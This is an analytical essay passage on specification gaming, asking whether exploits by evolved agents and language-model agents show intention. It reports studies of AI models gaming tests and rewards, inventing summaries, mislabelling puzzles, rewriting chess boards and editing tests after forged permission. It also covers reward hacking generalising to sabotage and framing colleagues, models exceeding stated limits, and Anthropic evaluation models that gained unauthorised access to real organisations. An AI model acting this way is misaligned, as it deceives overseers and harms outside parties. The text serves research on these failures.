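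The gliding humanoid is harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues compare it to the elbow-walker but call it an exploit, and they put it in their chapter on weaknesses in the environment. Yet Batra's team was also collecting varied gaits and removed the height limit to see what would emerge, so it is hard to say whether the robot did anything the team didn't want. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both collections, so the difference in labels doesn't come from unrelated groups of editors with different standards.

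The finer categories can depend on how designers later fixed the problem, even when the agents' behavior and the reasons for it are the same. Dharna and colleagues put the StarCraft agents that left the battlefield among exploits of the environment because the designers fixed the problem by changing the boundary. They explain that they would have moved the case to the chapter on flawed rewards if the designers had instead added a penalty to the reward.

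The claim about classification is correct, but it doesn't make gaming a matter of opinion. Once we know that Krčah wanted jumping, we can tell from the creatures' movements whether they jumped. The claim also doesn't explain how any exploit came about, since the elbow-walker would have moved the same way even if its makers had been disappointed.

### If exploits return, is the search process to blame?

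Someone might accept all this and still think that gaming belongs mainly to the learner. Krčah changed how he measured jumps, Ofria changed his test, and the StarCraft designers changed their benchmark, but another exploit appeared in each project. The search process stayed the same each time, so it looks like the common cause.

The search process helps cause exploits, but it also produces the behaviour researchers want, so explaining an exploit requires finding the flaw in the environment that allowed it. The same search process produced Sims's exploits and, once he had made enough repairs, his swimmers and walkers. Ofria's last repair worked without any change to how his organisms evolved.

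The search process stayed the same after each repair, but the specification also remained imperfect. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy is hackable when there are enough policies to choose from, so we should expect many repairs to leave another exploit available. The stories may also exaggerate how often exploits return, because a project with three exploits in a row makes a better anecdote than one with a single bug and a quick fix.

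The search process does have a bias, which Lehman and colleagues illustrate with two-wheeled robots that evolved to find a light. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would produce Braitenberg's simple wiring, in which a robot steers smoothly towards the light. Many robots instead reached it by spinning in loops. Random changes are much more likely to lead to spinning, because a very large range of connection strengths produces it, while smooth steering needs a delicate balance.

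The same bias could explain why exploits keep coming back. For instance, there are many more ways to be tall than to walk, so a search that rewards both will usually find tall creatures first. But the number of designs that produce an exploit depends on the bodies, the score and the simulator as well as the algorithm. The bias also doesn't always lead to gaming. The spinning robots did what Watson and Ficici asked, and they kept working at higher speeds, where the smooth steering failed.

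### What is left of the exclusionary claim

The traffic experiment shows that a property of the agent can explain an exploit. The simulator and the reward were the same for every network, but the larger networks stopped their cars while the smaller ones merged. Network size is a property of the policy itself, not just a fact about training. The Minecraft agents also support this conclusion, if the reports about them are right.

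These two cases are consistent with the weaker version, that the explanation never needs an intention, because neither a large network nor a habit of making real crafting tables is an intention.

The NetHack agent is a more serious challenge. It had to kill a particular monster, a mold, eat it, and then stop attacking the monsters it met, which it would normally have attacked. This looks like a plan to hallucinate the Oracle, but a few learned rules could produce the same behaviour. The game displays a short label while the player is hallucinating, and a policy of not attacking while the label is displayed would reproduce much of what the agent did. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could let the agent eat the mold but stop the other monsters from changing their appearance. An agent following a rule about the label would still stand next to a monster, even though the monster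 could never look like the Oracle.

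## Does the same explanation hold for language-model agents?

The NetHack agent may have needed only a few learned rules to find its imaginary Oracle, and Krčah's towers scored well without moving. These cases suggest that specification gaming isn't proof of intention, but they don't show that intention is always absent or never needed to explain it, because the same behaviour can have different causes. A door can slam because of the wind or because someone is angry, and we can't tell which from the slam alone.

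How much an exploit tells us about intention depends on how likely the system was to produce it anyway. By Bayes' rule,

odds of intention after seeing the exploit = odds before × P(exploit | intention) / P(exploit | no intention)

A search that rewards height will very probably produce tall towers with or without intention, so the towers barely change the odds that intention was involved. A different system's behavior could be much stronger evidence of intention, but we can't work out how strong from the towers.

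A language-model agent is a program that has been trained to continue text and can use tools, such as a command line. It receives its task in words, often with the rule it mustn't break, whereas the boat received pixels and a score. We could argue that the boat had no way to represent what its designers wanted. That argument fails for language models, but it doesn't follow that any of them cheats on purpose.

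### A generator that mislabelled its puzzles

*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a program that combines an evolutionary search with a language model to generate programming puzzles that are hard and as varied as possible. ACES keeps an archive of puzzles sorted by the combination of skills each one requires, such as recursion and geometry. At each step it chooses a target combination, gives the language model three puzzles from nearby parts of the archive, and prompts it to write new ones that require the target skills. A model then tries to solve each new puzzle 50 times. A puzzle scores higher when fewer attempts succeed, but ACES discards it if all 50 fail. Finally, a model labels the puzzle with the skills it requires.

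In early experiments with ACES, the generator sometimes wrote a simple, generic puzzle and listed the target skills in its description, even though solving the puzzle didn't require them. The labeller relied on the description, so ACES filed the puzzle under a rare combination of skills. This made the puzzle more likely to be used as an example, because a puzzle that is alone in its part of the archive is chosen every time ACES draws on that part. ACES therefore showed the generator more and more misleading descriptions, and the generator wrote more of its own. Pourcel and colleagues call this label hacking. They reduced it by having a model describe each puzzle separately, without any mention of the target skills.

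Selection spread the misleading descriptions, as it had spread the exploits of Sims's creatures. But the descriptions originally came from a language model that had been given the request, not from random mutation.

Dharna and colleagues cite the case as evidence that language models can "manipulate labeling systems to maximize perceived performance". That phrase ascribes an aim to the generator, but there is little evidence for one. ACES prompts its generator but doesn't retrain it, so no reward for convincing labels changed the generator's weights. The request named certain skills, and a program that produces plausible continuations of text might repeat them whether or not the puzzle used them. Researchers could test this by telling the generator that the labeller would see only the code. If it still listed skills that the puzzle didn't need, the lists probably weren't meant to fool the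 labeller.

Pourcel and colleagues also thought of an exploit that they never observed. A puzzle could accept any answer at random, one time in 50. At least one of the solver's 50 attempts would then succeed with probability

1 − (49/50)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If exactly one succeeded, the puzzle would score 98 out of 100 for difficulty, even if it was trivial. A generator looking for any route to a high score might have tried this, though it may not have had the information to work it out.

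### The same tasks, different models

There is better evidence that something inside a language model affects how often it exploits a task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tests different models on the same eight tasks. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty, and a program checks only the format of the answers. The model can exploit this by inventing a summary for the empty file without mentioning that the article was missing.

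In another task, the model sorts a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore. In one version, a message suggests replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model's own role. In the other, the message suggests replacing an assistant for the chat program Slack. The researchers subtract the rate at which the model ignores the second message from the rate at which it ignores the first. For example, a model that ignored the first 30% of the time and the second 10% of the time would have a rate of 20%. The subtraction removes the effect of reasons for ignoring such a message that have nothing to do with the model's own position.

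The researchers then compared four pairs of models. In each pair, a company or institute had trained the second model from the first, using reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and coding. The second model exploited the tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding tasks and by 43% in the others.

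The tasks were the same for both members of a pair, so the difference must come from the models themselves, as it came from network size in the traffic experiment. Intention isn't needed to explain it. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit them. Training may also have strengthened a habit of revising code until it passes every test, which is usually good but produces an exploit when a test is wrong.

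The effect of extra reasoning is also hard to interpret. All the models exploited the tasks more often at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but in three of six cases the error bars overlapped. Two of Anthropic's Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with reasoning switched off. If their exploits usually came from planning in the written reasoning, we would expect the opposite.

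The training environments surely produced these differences, as someone defending a relational reading could reply. But if a woman learned French from her teachers and can now read a letter that her brother can't, her knowledge explains the difference between them, even though she didn't acquire it alone. Timaite and Castelle write that people's perception of models as increasingly agentic is not simply a function of the models' weights. They may be right about perception, but the rate at which a model invents a summary can depend on its weights whether or not anyone thinks of it as an agent.

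### The same exploit, different generalisation

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with loopholes. The models that learned to exploit the loopholes also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. But when the training instructions described exploiting the loopholes as acceptable, models exploited them without the wider misbehaviour. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises these findings and reproduces them on a smaller scale.

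Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. They gave a special instruction during some of the training runs. They then put the trained models in unrelated situations, such as one where a model could frame a colleague to increase its influence. Models that learned to cheat without the instruction got misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36 in five training runs. Models that learned to cheat when trained with the instruction scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

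Someone who saw only the cheating in training couldn't have predicted which models would frame a colleague. The training must have left the two groups with different internal states, but that doesn't establish that either group intended anything while cheating. A sentence in the prompt made the difference, which also gives the relational view some support.

The result isn't fully settled. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment in which the prompt that asked the model to cheat led to the highest average rate of misalignment. They say their low rates and wide error bars make this finding hard to interpret.

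Jose and Stastny next tried giving the model the same framing in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. One opens with OpenAI's boat driving in circles. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. Yet once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher than before, up from 0.37 to 0.55.

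The model's statements about reward hacking were therefore a poor guide to how its training would generalise. Jose and Stastny suspect that ordinary pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents were too few to break the link. Other invented documents did influence the model when they created a new link. After the model was trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, and then learned to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny tested only one model in one environment, but nothing comparable could have happened to the agent controlling the boat, because it had no earlier associations with cheating that text could change.

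The meaning of an instruction seems to affect how much a model cheats. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on examples of cheating code. Instructions that encouraged cheating during training reduced it afterwards, while four unrelated instructions worked much worse. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated nearly all the time when their prompt contained a sentence pointing to the loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed that sentence. The paper concludes that the behaviour depends on the prompt and isn't deeply internalised.

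Those two descriptions are compatible, because a prompt can trigger behaviour that training has put in the weights. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained models on harmful advice, such as reckless tips about extreme sports, under a label that asked for it. When they later typed the label, between 12% and 32% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned in the informative comparisons. They then replaced the label with a special symbol that users can't type. On one model, typing the English label then produced misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% before. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

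### What a model says about its reasons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that models had exploited the scoring of its tasks and, when asked, had answered that users wouldn't want this. If we take these answers at face value, the models had information about what users wanted, which is one condition for cheating on purpose. But they may not have used that information until they were asked, and asking whether users would approve may itself suggest that they wouldn't.

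*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, warns against reading too much into such reports. It compares attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes with research on whether AI systems scheme against people. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her admirers treated this as a new phrase, but nobody had worked out how often two apt signs would occur together by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

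Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on AI: too much reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, and words like "pretend" that go beyond the evidence. One of their examples is a study which reported that language models often hacked the game when playing chess against a much stronger program. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 8%, and the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might have been bad moves.

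Summerfield and colleagues also point out that researchers dispute whether a model's written reasoning records how it reached its answer. In one experiment, researchers slipped hints into questions, and models often changed their answers to match but mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of those cases. So a model can exploit a loophole without writing anything about it, and we can't treat a written confession as an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. This makes it hard to show either that a model intended to exploit a loophole or that it didn't. Summerfield and colleagues say that the methods used so far don't support strong claims either way.

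They also argue that a language model resembles an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting character from one staged scenario. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the model intended a particular outcome, because an actor playing a thief still intends to pick up the wallet he steals on stage.

Some later experiments avoid the faults that Summerfield and colleagues describe. The email task has a control condition, and Jose and Stastny compared groups of training runs instead of quoting a striking transcript. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism applies more to METR's result, to the extent that the result relies on models' answers to questions.

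### The disputed incidents at Anthropic

An outside partner built cybersecurity exercises in which Anthropic's models had to find a piece of secret information in a simulated system. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. In four incidents, they gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

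Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and at the time regarded them as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed this. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew that reading and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It now judged their conduct misaligned because they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had kept pursuing the task recklessly.

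The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence that way only about 1% of the time.

The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model went beyond the exercise in about 45% of replays, whatever the evidence. If it had done so because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed how often it did.

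A reminder in the prompt could stop the behaviour, but it worked less often once the model had taken a few more turns. Anthropic added a sentence saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without this reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 55%, 45% and 40% of the time when one, two or three of its own turns came in between.

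Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as planned. This supports the causal part of a relational reading. But in a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The misconfiguration can't explain that difference, because all three models faced the same situation. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly saying that the situation was simulated.

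The models plausibly intended to complete the exercise, since the runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work and the models kept trying new approaches. It is much less clear whether Mythos 5 also intended to act against real organisations. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing. Its tools for examining the models' internal states gave only weak evidence that their statements were insincere. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

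Timaite and Castelle's worry about responsibility applies here, though they don't discuss the incidents. Blaming the models could draw attention away from whoever left the connection open. Anthropic's first account had the opposite risk, because blaming the misconfiguration drew attention away from the behaviour of models the company sells.

### When the instructions change and the loophole stays

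Both sides expect a model to behave differently when its instructions change, either because the instructions are part of the configuration, as on a relational reading, or because a model with intentions can take them into account. The effect of forbidding an exploit is therefore weak evidence about which side is right. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, explicit bans lowered the exploit rate of every model but one, which already had a low rate. The rate fell almost to zero in a sales task but much less in coding tasks. A learned habit of obeying bans and an intention to obey them would explain these results equally well.

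Other changes distinguish the explanations better. Relational authors haven't made predictions about these cases, so the table's entries are reconstructions of what each explanation implies. The middle column assumes that the model has learned to respond to certain cues without representing a high score as an outcome.

| New instructions, with the exploit still available | Learned responses to cues | An intention to score highly |
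|---|---|---|
| The same rule in different words | The exploit rate may change a lot | The rate stays about the same |
| A false statement that the exploit no longer earns points | The exploit continues | The exploit stops, if the model accepts the statement |
| A ban on one exploit that leaves another open | The banned exploit may stop, and nothing replaces it | The model looks for the other exploit |

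In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) changed what a model was allowed to do while keeping the task and the reward the same. In one set of tasks, a small language model completed jobs using an outside service and was allowed a limited number of requests. Exceeding the limit broke a stated rule but got more real work done, so it earned more reward. Training on the reward alone made the model more productive, but the model also broke the limit far more often. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking the rules, the trained model earned extra reward by breaking them in 97.9% of attempts on one task.

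Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty λ from the reward whenever the model broke a rule. If V_s is the most a model can earn by breaking the rules and V_c the most it can earn within them, obeying becomes the best policy when

λ > V_s − V_c

For instance, if the best rule-breaking run earned 0.9 and the best honest run earned 0.6, any penalty above 0.3 would make the honest run score higher. Shen used a penalty of 1. On 32 new tasks where the requirements changed during the work, the share that models completed without breaking a rule rose from 53.1% to 89.1%, and they got just as much real work done.

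The models trained with the penalty also adapted when Shen gave them wider permission, and they complied with rules worded differently. A model that had only learned to make few requests probably would not have adapted. These models seem to have responded to what the rule allowed, which is some evidence that they represented it. The models trained without the penalty are harder to interpret. They may have represented the limit and exceeded it anyway, or they may have ignored the sentence stating it. To find out, researchers could look for a representation of the limit inside the network, as others did for the cheese's position in the mouse's network.

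*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) also kept the task the same and changed the information around it. Three models had to repair software, but one of the tests was wrong and they were told not to edit it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did not edit the test under any of the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol edited it only after a forged message gave permission, and only with tools that made editing easy. Zhang concludes that compliance is not a property of the prompt alone or the model alone.

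That conclusion is reasonable, but the samples are very small. Sol edited the test in two of seven attempts with the easy tools and in none of seven with the harder ones. If the tools made no difference, both edits would still fall in the same group of seven about 46% of the time. The forged message also makes intention harder to judge, because a model that accepts false permission may be trying to follow the rules.

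One of Anthropic's replay experiments comes closest to the last row of the table. The researchers added a line to the evidence stating outright that the target was on the public internet. Mythos 5 then always gave up the approach it had been about to take, but in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. That looks more like pursuing an outcome than repeating a routine, although the model could also continue from a long record of its own earlier attempts.
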